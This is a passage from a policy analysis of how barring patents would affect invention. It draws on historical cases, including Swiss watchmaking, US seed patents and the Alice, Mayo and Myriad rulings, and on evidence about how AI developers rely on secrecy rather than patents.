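Several legal scholars doubt that patents convey much useful information. Benjamin Roin wrote in 2005 that they play "an insignificant role in promoting R&D spillovers", meaning that other researchers gain little from them. In Gross's summary, Roin, Jeanne Fromer and Alan Devlin argue that much of what a patent contains is available elsewhere, and that lawyers draft patents to claim as much and reveal as little as possible. Inventors also have a reason not to read patents. Furman and colleagues explain that a court is more likely to find an infringement wilful if the infringer had read the patent.

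If these scholars are right, the public loses little information when patents are barred. But Gross cites a survey of researchers by Lisa Larrimore Ouellette, another legal scholar, which found that inventors in some fields, such as nanotechnology, do use patents for background knowledge. Baruffaldi and Simeth also conclude from her work that publication delays can keep inventors from learning about the latest technology. A patent might therefore contain useful information but be published too late for a specialist to learn much from it.

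Surveys show what people say they read, and the library study adds evidence of what they did with it. After a library opened, the increase in patents came mainly from those containing words that were new to the area but already used in patents elsewhere. That is hard to explain if nobody was learning from the documents. The increase was strongest in chemistry, where a patent can specify a compound exactly. Furman and colleagues regard this as qualified support for the critics, which seems right, because patents teach chemists a good deal but don't necessarily teach people in other fields as much.

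The critics' argument also concerns only the patent document. An inventor with a patent can safely describe the work in a journal or at a trade fair, because others still need permission to use it. A patent bar would make talking riskier, so it could silence some inventors even in a field where nobody reads patents. De Rassenfosse and colleagues measure the combined effect of the document and this wider disclosure, and cannot separate the two. They do find that the loss of citations is clear only among inventors more than 500 kilometres away, who are less likely to hear about the work in person and more likely to depend on written sources.

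### How much of this a patent bar would cause

The studies of publication delay allow a rough estimate of how much lost disclosure matters. If each year of delay had the same proportional effect that Baruffaldi and Simeth found for one year, three extra years would reduce a patent's citations by about 29 per cent. De Rassenfosse and colleagues found reductions of 29 to 41 per cent for secrecy orders of at least three years. The comparison is crude, since one study counts citations to the delayed patent and the other counts citations to the work behind it, but it suggests that lost disclosure could account for most of the fall in follow-on invention. This makes sense because a missing patent does not by itself stop others from building on an invention.

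The size of this effect under a bar on patents would depend on how many inventors kept their inventions secret. Suppose half the inventions that firms would have patented became trade secrets, and the other half became public through papers or products. If secrecy reduced later work on an invention by 30 to 40 per cent, follow-on work in the field would fall by 15 to 20 per cent. The fall would be larger if the bar also led firms not to start some projects.

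For an ordinary technology, economists count this as a harm. For a dangerous one, it may be what lawmakers wanted, and a bar on patents could slow the technology partly by driving it into secrecy. But the slowdown would affect outsiders who never learn of the method, while the firm that holds the secret could keep developing it as fast as before. The half that became public might even spread faster than it would have with patents, since nobody would need a licence to use it. The secrecy-order studies cannot measure that effect, because their inventions went from being secret to being patented and were never free to copy.

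## Studies of industries and countries without patents

The closest comparisons for a patent bar are cases where inventors could not get patents but were still free to publish, sell and copy. Some nineteenth-century countries had no patent law. American plant breeders could not get full patents on seeds until 1985, and between 2012 and 2014 the US Supreme Court ruled out patents in parts of medicine and software. These cases give some idea of how inventors respond when they cannot get patents, though none was an attempt to hold back a dangerous technology.

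### Countries without a patent law

In 1851 Switzerland had no patent law, and Denmark protected only a few manufacturing processes. The Netherlands abolished its patents in 1869. Invention in such countries can't be measured by counting patents, so Moser, in *How Do Patent Laws Influence Innovation?* (2003; final version 2005), used the catalogues of two world's fairs, held in London in 1851 and Philadelphia in 1876. Local and national commissions chose the exhibits for novelty and usefulness and rejected more than two thirds of applicants. International juries awarded medals to the best exhibits. Moser classified almost 33,000 exhibits and concentrated on about 18,000 from northern Europe.

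The countries without patents still produced plenty of inventions. In 1851 Switzerland sent 110 exhibits per million inhabitants, second only to Belgium with 117, and ranked third in top medals per head. Denmark was in the middle, with 37 exhibits per million. Countries with long patent terms sent more exhibits in total, but the difference disappeared once Moser adjusted for population.

Moser's data are weak evidence about the amount of invention. Only four of the 22 national observations come from countries without patents, and all of those countries were small, so it is hard to separate the effect of patents from that of size. Swiss and Danish firms could also copy foreign inventions for free, which may have made up for a weaker incentive to invent at home. On the other hand, inventors without patents had a reason to keep new devices off public display. If they did, the catalogues understate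 how much the Swiss invented.

What people invented differed much more clearly. The table gives the shares that Moser's statistical model predicts for countries with and without patent laws.

| Share of exhibits | Without patent laws | With patent laws |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific instruments, 1851 | 28% | 8% |
| Scientific instruments, 1876 | 19% | 6% |
| Food processing, 1851 | 2% | 4% |
| Food processing, 1876 | about 25% | 16% |

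British inventors seldom patented instruments or food inventions, although they could. In 1851 fewer than one in ten British exhibits in these fields mentioned a patent, compared with 38 per cent in manufacturing machinery. Countries without patents had a somewhat smaller share of machinery among their exhibits. Moser (2012) later reported that 89 per cent of all British exhibits in 1851 were unpatented, and that inventors relied on patents mainly where rivals could easily work out how a thing was made.

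Swiss instruments were hard to reverse-engineer. Twelve experts working with the German commission at the London fair tried and failed to reconstruct a Swiss inventor's watch springs. To protect a secret mechanism they shared, a group of watchmakers in one Swiss valley agreed to take no apprentices, and they kept to the agreement from 1823 to 1840. This must have limited how much the trade could grow.

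Moser explains the pattern by comparing a patent, which gives full protection for a fixed time, with a secret, which can last for ever but may leak. Suppose an invention loses a tenth of its value each year as it ages. A fifteen-year patent is then worth about 7.9 times the first year's income. If ageing and leaks together reduce a secret's income by 12 per cent a year, the secret is worth 8.3 times the first year's income, so the inventor will choose secrecy. If they reduce it by 20 per cent a year, the secret is worth only 5 times, so the inventor will choose a patent. Removing patents would cut the value of the second invention by more than a third but not affect the first, which gives inventors reason to move into fields where secrets are easier to keep.

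Dutch margarine makers copied one invention and kept another secret. The French chemist Hippolyte Mège-Mouriès was willing to explain his process to others because he had a French patent from 1869. The patent had no force in the Netherlands, where two firms, Jurgens and Van den Bergh, began making margarine in 1871. Van den Bergh later developed a more palatable version and kept the method secret. As late as 1905, Jurgens had not discovered it, despite trying chemical analysis and questioning Van den Bergh's workers.

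Food processing rose from 11 per cent of Dutch exhibits in 1851 to about 36 per cent in 1876. It is unclear how much of this rise was a response to the abolition of patents, because the Dutch had patents for eighteen of those twenty-five years, and food also grew from 4 to 16 per cent in countries that kept patents. There is a similar doubt about Switzerland. Watchmaking was already well established there, and the country may have managed without patents because its main trades did not need them.

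Donges and Selgert (2021) also counted world's fair exhibits, in German states that replaced their own patent rules with Prussia's. The number of exhibits rose after the change, and they attribute the increase to greater competition and freer circulation of knowledge. These states still granted patents, so the study shows only that patent rules more favourable to competitors can increase invention.

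Evidence from the world's fairs partly supports the secrecy claim. Inventors in countries without patents seem to have chosen work that they could hide, though they did not necessarily hide work that they would otherwise have patented. If patents were refused for only one technology, inventors could also move to a field where patents were still available, which Swiss inventors could not do at home. The barred field might therefore lose more inventors than any single field lost in Switzerland.

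### Patents for American seeds

Seeds are easy to copy, because a farmer who buys them once can grow more. Hybrid seed, which breeders produce by crossing two inbred lines, is an exception. Its offspring have different mixtures of genes and yield poorly, so farmers have to buy new seed every year. In 1982 American farmers sowed over 90 per cent of their wheat land with saved seed, but only 5 per cent of their corn land, because corn was mostly hybrid.

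*Flowers of Invention* (Moscona, 2026) used this difference to measure what patents add. In 1985 an appeals board at the US patent office ruled for the first time that ordinary patents could cover seeds and plants. Breeders of corn, cucumbers and squash gained little, because these crops have separate male and female flowers and are easy to hybridise. Breeders of wheat, barley, beans and carrots had the most to gain, because these crops have both sexes in one flower, which makes hybrids very difficult to produce.

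Moscona could not use patents to measure invention either, since there were none on seeds before 1985. Instead he counted the new varieties on a list that the US Department of Agriculture keeps to prevent fraud in the seed market. Before 1985, crops that were hard to hybridise and other crops were on similar trends. In the following ten years, new varieties of the hard-to-hybridise crops rose by 119 per cent relative to the others. When Moscona left out the quarter of crops with the most new varieties, the estimate dropped to about 76 per cent.

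Private research spending also rose for the crops that gained protection, while public research did not change significantly. The spending data include private money only for projects that also had some public funding, so they are less reliable than the list of varieties. Yields of these crops rose by 11 per cent relative to the others, which suggests that the new varieties were improvements and not just new names.

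Share prices are further evidence that patents mattered more for crops that were difficult to hybridize. When a company received a patent on a crop such as wheat, its daily stock return rose by about 0.6 percentage points around the date of the grant. A patent on a hybrid of a crop such as corn made almost no difference.

This is the best evidence so far for the suppression claim, although it concerns the introduction of patents, not their removal. If the effect is the same in reverse, a bar on patents would leave these crops with fewer than half the new varieties they would otherwise have. Some of the gap could reflect breeders switching from hybrid crops, but Moscona reports that varieties of the newly protected crops increased substantially in their own right. Breeding would not stop completely under a bar, because public research would continue and breeders of hybrids could still make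 money.

The size of the effect probably depends on how easily seeds are copied. Secrecy could not protect wheat breeders, because anyone who bought their seed could grow more of it.

### Software after *Alice*

Three Supreme Court decisions took patents away from inventors who had been able to get them:

- In *Mayo v. Prometheus* (2012), the Court rejected a patent on giving a patient a drug, measuring what the body turns it into and judging what the level means, because this relied on a law of nature.
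- In *Association for Molecular Pathology v. Myriad Genetics* (2013), it held that isolating a natural piece of human DNA does not make it patentable, although DNA that scientists make in altered form can be.
- In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), it held that putting an abstract idea on a computer, in this case a way of settling financial trades through a third party, does not make the idea patentable.

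*Alice* affected the most companies. Acikalin, Caskurlu and colleagues (2024), in *Intellectual Property Protection Lost and Competition*, estimate that it led to at least 3,237 fewer patents a year. They trained a language model on applications that the patent office had rejected because of *Alice*, then used it to identify existing patents that would probably fail in court. The model flagged 111,420 of the 642,678 patents in the affected areas. This let the researchers compare publicly listed companies by how much of their patent portfolio was at risk.

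The results below are for companies with substantially greater exposure (one standard deviation more). Where there are two figures, the first is for patents weighted by their estimated value and the second is for patents weighted by their citations.

| Outcome after 2014 | Small firms | Large firms |
|---|---|---|
| Patents relative to sales | down 68% or 49% | down 51% or 75% |
| Research spending relative to sales | up 93% or 56% | no significant change |
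| Mentions of non-disclosure agreements in annual reports | up 46% | no significant change |
| Market value relative to book value | down 13% or 11% | no significant change |

Patenting collapsed, but small firms' research spending rose as a share of sales. Acikalin and colleagues think these firms spent more on research to regain the lead they had lost. Falling sales may explain part of the rise, but it is still hard to find any suppression of research in these figures.

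There are signs of both secrecy and copying. Firms mentioned non-disclosure agreements much more often, which suggests more secrecy, although a firm may mention them more without keeping more secrets. In Managing IP's *Alice five years on*, in-house lawyers at Alibaba and at companies in medical devices, insurance and software reported greater use of trade secrets. Start-ups with venture capital also moved into the small firms' markets, and competitors' products became more like the small firms' own. Acikalin and colleagues conclude that rivals were adopting technology that patents had protected.

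Large firms lost patents too, but they faced fewer lawsuits and their sales grew faster. They also spent less buying companies that held patents, perhaps because they could now use the technology without paying for it.

Other studies also found that software development continued. Helmers and Love (2025), in *Patent Protection and Software Firm Financing*, followed software start-ups through their funding rounds and eventual sales or stock market listings, and found that those more exposed to *Alice* did no better or worse than the rest. Jurek (2023), in *Essay on Innovation and Finance*, found no effect on the number of new firms, although large exposed companies created fewer jobs and opened fewer new sites. Jurek also found that companies shifted towards improving their existing products. A bar on patents might therefore change the kind of work companies do even if the total amount does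 not fall.

Software firms could still make money without patents, because copyright stopped rivals from copying their code and a firm could earn a good deal from being first or from running the software on its own computers. *Alice* also left many software patents in force, so a complete bar on patents could have a larger effect.

### Medical tests after *Mayo* and *Myriad*

The *Myriad* decision quickly made an existing invention cheaper. Myriad Genetics had already found the BRCA genes and developed tests for them, so refusing the patents could not prevent that research. According to R Street's *Coalition Letter in Opposition to S. 2140*, which opposes a bill to restore patent eligibility, five laboratories announced rival tests on the day of the ruling. The price fell from $4,000 to between $1,000 and $2,300. In a written question to Peschin (2026), a witness at a Senate hearing, a senator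 described a later fall from thousands of dollars to hundreds.

The people who brought the case against Myriad wanted to use the technology. Leonard (2026), a past president of the pathologists' association that sued, had spent her career developing and overseeing genetic tests. Rapid copying is good when a test is useful, but if the invention had been dangerous, refusing the patent after someone had developed it would have given more people access to it.

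Moscona notes that Sampat and Williams (2019) found no evidence that patents on human genes hindered follow-on innovation. If such patents do not hinder it, refusing them would do little to speed up later research on known genes. But as Moscona points out, this finding does not show whether the prospect of a patent leads firms to make new discoveries, which is the question the seed study addresses.

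Research may have suffered more from *Mayo*, which concerned methods of diagnosis. *Molecular Diagnostic Patenting After Mayo v. Prometheus* (Chien et al., 2025) examined applications and grants from 2010 to 2019. Patents became harder to get, but applicants changed what they claimed and the total did not fall, although there was some decline among small American firms. The narrower patents are also less likely to block other researchers. Any bar that leaves room for redrafting may have the same result, mainly changing how lawyers describe the inventions.

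The evidence on investment is less clear. *Analysis finds VC investment in diagnostics took $9.3B hit in four years* (McCarty, 2021) reports an estimate that *Mayo* cost the industry $9.3 billion in venture capital. According to the coalition letter, investment in diagnostics rose from $6.2 billion in 2013 to more than $17 billion in 2018. Both could be true, because investment can grow and still be lower than it would have been with patents. But the rise makes it difficult to argue that the rulings crippled the industry.

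Some molecular tests may never have reached patients. Iancu (2026), in *Questions for the Record*, cites an interview study by Liddicoat and colleagues as evidence that *Mayo* and *Myriad* reduced the development of some of these tests. Such losses would not show up in total investment if the money went to other tests.

### What investors said and did

For *Patent Eligibility and Investment* (2020), Taylor surveyed venture capital and private equity investors about the Supreme Court's patent eligibility decisions. He told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the decisions had reduced investment and shifted it out of particular industries, with the greatest effects in biotechnology, medical devices, pharmaceuticals, and software and the Internet.

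Taylor's results show that some investors care about patents, but they are not a good measure of how much money moved. In a later presentation, Taylor reported replies from 474 of the 14,641 investors he contacted (about 3 per cent), representing 422 of 3,304 firms (13 per cent). Written Description (2019), a law blog, described the sample as somewhat representative, though it included too many investors in information technology and early-stage companies. People with strong views on patents were probably more likely to answer, and investors who say they would avoid unpatentable technology may still invest in it if they find a good company. In software, the start-ups most exposed to *Alice* did no worse than others.

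Broad investment trends are also hard to interpret. In *Declining Patent Reliability and Venture Capital Reallocation*, Schultz (2025) calculates that industries that rely heavily on patents received over half of American venture capital in 2004 but only 28 per cent in 2017. The share going to pharmaceutical start-ups fell from 7 per cent to less than 1 per cent. These shares could have fallen simply because investors put more money into other industries. The period also begins eight years before *Mayo*. Weaker patents may have contributed to the shift, but the figures do not show how much.

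The argument over these rulings continued at a Senate hearing in July 2026. Lee (2026), speaking for a trade association of computer and communications companies, said that the current limits had supported innovation and investment. Iancu, a former patent office director who wants eligibility restored, argued that "rational firms substitute secrecy" when patents become unreliable, and that secrecy favours large companies because they can afford to protect their secrets.

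The *Alice* study supports part of each argument. Large firms gained from the ruling, as Iancu would expect, but small firms became more secretive while large firms showed no significant change in secrecy. Lee is right that research did not collapse. But his association represents an industry in which large companies gained from the ruling, and the small firms that lost value may not share its view of the current limits.

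### Which features predict the outcome

The table sets these cases beside nuclear weapons. Its last column gives the most likely reason that people kept working without patents, or stopped.

| Case | Amount of work | Secrecy and copying | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss and Danish instruments, 1851 | Unusually large share of exhibits | Makers guarded their methods | Rivals could not reconstruct the products |
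| Machinery in countries without patents | Somewhat smaller share of exhibits | Products were easier to copy | Secrecy offered little protection |
| Dutch margarine, from 1871 | Two firms entered the business | Firms copied the first recipe and kept an improvement secret | The recipe was free, and the improvement was hard to analyse |
| Wheat and similar US crops before 1985 | Probably fewer than half the new varieties that patents would have brought | Farmers copied by replanting | Private breeders could not keep control of the seed |
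| Hybrid US crops before 1985 | Private breeding was profitable | Breeders kept the parent plants | Farmers had to buy new seed each year |
| BRCA tests after *Myriad* | More laboratories offered tests | Rivals entered at once, but Myriad kept its data private | The discovery was complete and public |
| Diagnostic methods after *Mayo* | Disputed | Patenting continued with narrower claims | Applicants could redraft |
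| Software after *Alice* | No clear fall | Small firms became more secretive, and rivals copied | Firms had copyright, a head start and other patents |
| US nuclear weapons after 1946 | Enormous growth | The government classified the work | The government paid |

Without patents, ease of copying is the best guide to whether private firms will keep developing a product. They did well with watch springs and hybrid corn, which customers could not reproduce. Customers could reproduce wheat seed, so breeders did less work on it. In these cases, the lack of patents favored secrecy when inventors could hide how a product worked, as with the watch spring, and slowed development when secrecy offered no protection, as with wheat.

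Timing also matters, as the theory predicts. By the time of the *Myriad* ruling, the genes were known and the tests existed, so the main effect was to let in competitors. If lawmakers refuse patents only after a technique has proved dangerous, the main effect may be the same, unless the inventor has kept the technique secret.

When research is publicly funded, it can be that neither consideration affects how much work is done. Neither American public research on crops nor work on nuclear weapons depended noticeably on patents. Firm size is a less reliable guide to the effect of weaker patents. Acikalin and colleagues found that small companies raised their research spending after *Alice* while large ones made no significant change, but Jurek found that large companies exposed to the ruling created fewer jobs.

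How much lawmakers can learn from these studies depends on how broad the exclusion was. Before 1985, seed breeders had only weak substitutes for patents, and giving them patents had a large effect. After *Mayo* and *Alice*, many applicants could still get a patent by changing their claims, so the small changes in research that followed may be due more to gaps in those rulings than to patents mattering little.

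## How AI companies protect their research: surveys, patent filings and trade secrets

A patent bar can discourage AI research only if AI companies rely on patents to pay for it, and the leading developers seem to rely on them very little. OpenAI and Anthropic apply for few patents and keep many of their methods secret. But other large companies apply for hundreds of AI patents a year, and a patent can help its owner bargain with rivals or attract investors even if the owner never sues.

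### What companies say protects their inventions

*Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) reports a 1994 survey of 1,478 industrial research laboratories at American manufacturers. Companies typically protected their profits in several ways at once, but in most industries they relied least on patents and most on secrecy and on reaching the market first. Chief Justice Burger had assumed in *Kewanee* that hardly anyone with a patentable invention would rely on secrecy instead.

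Chemical companies commonly patented inventions to stop rivals from developing substitutes, while makers of semiconductors and telecommunications equipment were much more likely to use patents to force rivals to negotiate. An AI system is more like a semiconductor, since it combines many separate inventions and no single patent covers the whole.

The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a US government agency, now asks companies that do or fund research similar questions. The table shows the share of them that rated each kind of protection "very important" in 2022, according to NCSES's *Importance of types of intellectual property protections to companies*.

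| Companies | Patents | Trade secrets |
|---|---|---|
| All companies in the survey | 28.1% | 45.5% |
| Software publishers | 16.2% | 45.0% |
| Data processing and hosting | 25.0% | 47.8% |
| Semiconductors and other electronic components | 31.1% | 48.9% |
| Machinery for making semiconductors | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Scientific research services | 46.6% | 55.6% |
| Pharmaceuticals | 59.2% | 64.7% |
| Companies with 10–19 employees | 27.3% | 48.5% |
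| Companies with 25,000 or more employees | 58.3% | 66.7% |

Software publishers were almost three times as likely to rate trade secrets very important as to rate patents very important, and 61.5 per cent rated patents not important. Even drug companies, which depend on patents more than most, rated trade secrets slightly higher. NCSES found a similar preference for trade secrets in the earlier 2018 survey, in which 51.7 per cent of all companies rated them very important and 31.3 per cent said the same of patents.

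NCSES's *Companies with intellectual property protection methods, by industry* reports a broader survey for 2021, which included companies that did no research. Among software publishers, 17.0 per cent had patents, 40.1 per cent had trade secrets and 65.1 per cent had nondisclosure agreements or noncompete clauses, so some companies probably guard confidential information without thinking of it as a trade secret.

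These surveys are an imperfect guide to AI because they have no separate category for AI companies, and the answers for 2022 mostly describe the industry before ChatGPT appeared late that year. (NCSES asks about intellectual property only in even-numbered years.) The surveys also do not measure how much research a company would give up if it could not get patents. A company may rate trade secrets very important and still have some projects that are worthwhile only with a patent.

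The biggest companies were about twice as likely as the smallest to rate patents very important, and an article on the economics site VoxEU reports that size explains a significant share of the variation in companies' use of intellectual property. A big company can spread the cost of a patent department over many products, and it has more rivals to bargain with.

### What AI developers file

The same difference between larger and smaller companies appears in AI patent applications. Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate* gives figures from IFI Claims, a patent data company, for US applications in 2025. Samsung had 682, Google 671 and Microsoft 585. OpenAI had 27 and Anthropic seven, while DeepSeek and xAI had none.

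Because of the 18-month delay in publication, some applications from 2025 were still confidential when IFI Claims did its count. But the delay affects every company, so it can hardly explain why Google had 25 times as many applications as OpenAI.

Google has many patents and OpenAI has few, yet both train some of the world's most capable models, so a frontier developer can evidently work either way. Some of the gap must come from larger companies selling a wider range of products. Samsung, for example, can patent uses of AI in phones and televisions. A company with few patents may also be open about its research. DeepSeek has published papers on its training methods and lets anyone download its models.

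Patent offices around the world granted 107,279 AI patents in 2025, 83 per cent more than three years earlier. US patent applications for AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, rose by 40 per cent in a year. A patent bar that covered all of AI would therefore affect many companies, even if it hardly affected OpenAI or Anthropic.

OpenAI's patents mainly cover what its products do. In August 2024, the patent law blog IPKat reported in *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* that eleven of the company's patents and applications had become public that year, and that the patent office had already granted nine, some within nine or ten months of filing. They covered using language models to write and edit text, make images and write code, and ways of connecting a model to other software.

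One of these patents covers a method of editing text in which a model writes something from a user's instructions, then replaces part of it when the user gives new instructions. The last step is to train the model further on data such as labelled examples of its output. The OpenAI patents describe training only in broad terms. A competitor who read them would learn little about building a model like ChatGPT that it could not learn by using ChatGPT.

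This is roughly what economic theory predicts, because rivals can see a product feature but not a training method. If Congress had barred patents on training methods before 2024, OpenAI would have had to change some of these patents, but the public would have lost very little information.

### Which AI inventions can get a patent

A patent bar removes only patents that inventors could otherwise have obtained, and US law already rules out many AI patents. Recentive Analytics sued the broadcaster Fox for infringing its patents on using machine learning to schedule live events and choose which programmes to broadcast where. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), the appeals court for patent cases held the patents invalid because they only applied ordinary machine learning to a new task. Sidney Wright, a law student writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, explains that an inventor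 now has to show a concrete improvement in how the AI itself works.

The patent office has been more generous than the courts. In September 2025, a panel that included the office's director withdrew an objection to an application from the AI company DeepMind, in a case called *Ex parte Desjardins*. The application covered a way of training a model on new tasks without damaging its performance on earlier ones, which the panel accepted as an improvement to the model. The office made the decision a binding precedent for its own appeals board and revised its instructions to examiners to match. The courts do not have to follow the office's view, so a patent it grants on this basis may still fail in a lawsuit.

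Under these rules, a better way of training models to break into computers is probably patentable, but using an existing model to do so probably isn't. A bar on patenting hazardous AI techniques would therefore mainly affect new training methods and model designs, since the law already excludes many of the uses.

Wright thinks current patent law leaves even more unprotected, including model architecture, tuning methods, training data and the knowledge of which approaches failed. After *Desjardins*, this seems wrong as a general rule for architecture and tuning methods. Companies can keep training data and knowledge of failed approaches secret but can't patent them, although a company might patent a new way of filtering its data.

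Even when an AI company can get a patent, it may not be worth much. Wright points out that the application process often takes longer than the technology stays useful. The owner of a patent on a training method would also have trouble catching infringers, because rivals train their models inside their own data centres. In the earlier model, both problems reduce P, the amount the company expects to earn with a patent.

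### What stays secret, and what it is worth

AI developers keep secret their methods and some of the measurements that would show how fast they are improving. A language model first learns by predicting text, a stage called pretraining, and its *pretraining loss* falls as its predictions get better. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures going back to GPT-3.5 and proposed that laboratories use loss to help set limits on their own progress. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and remarked that laboratories rarely share such data.

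The figures show how much the models improved, but not how the companies improved them. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cites an estimate that loss in OpenAI's models has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. The models' measured capabilities have not sped up as much, and researchers disagree on why.

Kaplan's article suggests that the hidden methods are very valuable. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new records, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. According to Radar Digital, Kaplan attributes this efficiency to rapid algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods rather than more computing power.

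Some of the improvement in AI models comes after pretraining, when developers use reinforcement learning to reward a model for good answers. Radar Digital reports that the Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of capabilities. Customers noticed that the later models were better, but using them would not have revealed how Anthropic had trained them.

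METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, saw confidential evidence when it examined how far AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic removed from the public version most of what METR's researchers had found most informative. The company said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A company has other reasons to keep its research secret, but this one is believable, and it would apply whether or not Anthropic could get patents.

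An example with invented figures shows why a large developer can profit from secrecy. Suppose it spends $1 billion a year on computing power for training and finds a method that gives the same results for 20 per cent less. The method saves $200 million a year. If rivals find it after six months, the company has still gained $100 million. If the research cost $10 million, then S, the amount the company expects to earn without a patent, is ten times C, the cost of the research.

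A company that spends $5 million a year on training would save only $500,000 in the same six months. To recover $10 million, it would have to sell the method to larger companies, which would be easier with a patent. Secrecy is therefore worth most to companies that can use an invention on a large scale themselves.

### How the secrets get out

S also depends on how long the secrets last. Employees can take a method with them when they change jobs. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, generally does not enforce agreements that stop people from working for a competitor, so companies there have to rely on nondisclosure agreements and trade secret lawsuits.

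Proving theft can be hard. Tishler (2026), in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, imagines an engineer who leaves an AI laboratory without taking any files but knows which questions best draw out a particular model's abilities. A court might still treat this knowledge as a trade secret. Wright says that Americans filed more than 1,200 trade secret cases in a recent year. That number covers every industry, and nobody knows how many AI secrets move between companies without a lawsuit.

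Researchers also publish a good deal voluntarily. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public training recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models on the combinations and tested them on fairly easy questions. Better data accounted for a 12-fold gain in efficiency, meaning that a model could reach the same score with a twelfth of the computing power, and better recipes accounted for a 3.7-fold gain.

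Anyone could have used these improvements, because they were all public. A company's secret method is therefore worth only as much as its lead over public knowledge, which keeps growing. The experiment used at most 10¹⁹ operations, about ten million times fewer than the largest models in Kaplan's comparison used, so the proportions may be different in the most advanced models. But if data matter this much, a large part of the progress comes from something companies can seldom patent.

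A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without learning how its owner trained it. In *distillation*, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Developers distill their own models to produce cheaper versions, and Anthropic has called the technique "widely used and legitimate", as Tishler notes. The disputes are about companies that send huge numbers of questions to a competitor's model and train on the answers.

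In February 2026 OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect answers for training. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In April the White House accused China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns". That month Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three American companies had begun sharing information to detect attempts to copy their models.

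Distillation also happens between American companies. According to Tishler, Elon Musk admitted in court in 2026 that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. She also compares the reported cost of developing ChatGPT-5, more than $2 billion, with about $6 million for DeepSeek's R1. Her comparison makes distillation look cheaper than it is, because the $6 million covers only the additional computing power for one round of training.

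American courts have not settled whether distillation is theft of a trade secret or lawful reverse engineering. The companies' terms of service forbid it, but anyone can pay to use the models. Tishler thinks a case about insurance quotes may help the AI companies. The defendants had used a program to collect more than 43 million quotes from a public website in four days. The court held that each quote was public, but that collecting so many could still be improper.

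Patents on training methods would do little to stop distillation, because a company that distils a model trains on the model's answers and does not need the method that produced it. An American patent also would not cover training done in China. Distillation therefore reduces what a developer can earn from a training method, with or without a patent. This may discourage some research, but refusing patents would not make that effect much worse.

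### Who would do less research under a bar?

Suppose Congress barred patents on AI techniques whose main purpose is dangerous, such as a method of training models to break into computer networks. The table gives guesses of how much less work each kind of organisation would do on the barred techniques over the following five years or so. Nobody has studied a bar of this kind, so the guesses are based on the surveys, the patent filings and the cases in other industries.

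| Organisation | Likely fall in work | Likely effect on secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | 0–2% | Very little, since the methods are mostly secret already |
| Large company with many patents | 0–5% | Some increase |
| Start-up | 5–20% | A larger increase |
| University | 0–2% | None, and perhaps earlier publication |
| Chip maker | 0–10% | Little, since rivals can examine the chips |
| State laboratory | None | None, since the government decides what to release |

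A frontier developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic earns money by selling access to its models. A better training method improves those models, and the added revenue is usually far above the cost of developing the method, even without a patent. A bar on patents might therefore stop a few projects of marginal value. It would also cause little extra secrecy, because these companies did not patent much of this work before.

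Google, Microsoft and Samsung have more patents to lose, but they can also use an invention across many of their own products, so most of their projects should still be profitable without a patent. Refusing patents would probably affect their disclosure more than their research, since they apply for hundreds of AI patents a year. The public would lose little knowledge if those applications reveal as little about training as OpenAI's patents do.

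Start-ups would probably respond most. A start-up might need $5 million to develop a hacking tool and hope to sell itself to a larger company, for an average of $12 million with a patent. Without a patent, buyers would pay less, because the staff could leave and take the method with them. If buyers would still pay $7 million, the start-up would go ahead and keep the method secret, but at $4 million it would work on something else. The software start-ups most exposed to *Alice* did no worse than others, which is why the estimate is no higher than 20 per cent. But many of those companies could still get some patents, whereas a complete bar would leave a start-up with none on its main invention.

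Universities pay for most of their research with grants, and their researchers want to publish. A bar on patenting a technique would take away some licensing income and make it harder to found a company around the technique. But researchers might publish sooner if they didn't have to file a patent application first, and anyone could then copy the method without a licence. The university would also lose the power to forbid harmful uses through its licences, as the Broad Institute has done with CRISPR.

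Patents matter more to some parts of the chip industry than to software. Competitors can buy a chip and take it apart, although copying it takes years of engineering and access to a very expensive factory. The upper estimate of 10 per cent applies only if lawmakers deliberately include hardware. A chip that can run a dangerous model can nearly always run harmless ones too, so a patent bar based on an invention's principal purpose would rarely cover it.

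A state laboratory does not need patent income, and the nuclear weapons laboratories grew greatly under a patent bar. Refusing patents would affect a foreign state laboratory even less, since it is not subject to American law.

These estimates may be too low if patents are worth more to AI companies than the income they bring in directly. A company sued over a patent can threaten to countersue with its own, so even a developer that never intends to sue first may want some. IPKat inferred from OpenAI's hurry to get its patents granted that the company wanted to be able to enforce them or use them in negotiations. The National Science Board's *Intellectual Property Measures in Context* (2026) notes that companies also use patents to block rivals and raise their costs.

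A narrow bar would barely reduce this bargaining power. No one could hold a patent on a barred technique and sue over it, so companies would need fewer defensive patents in that field. They would keep their patents on ordinary products, which make up nearly all of what IPKat found in OpenAI's collection. The argument is stronger against a bar on all AI patents, because an AI company sued by a chip maker or phone company would have no patents with which to countersue.

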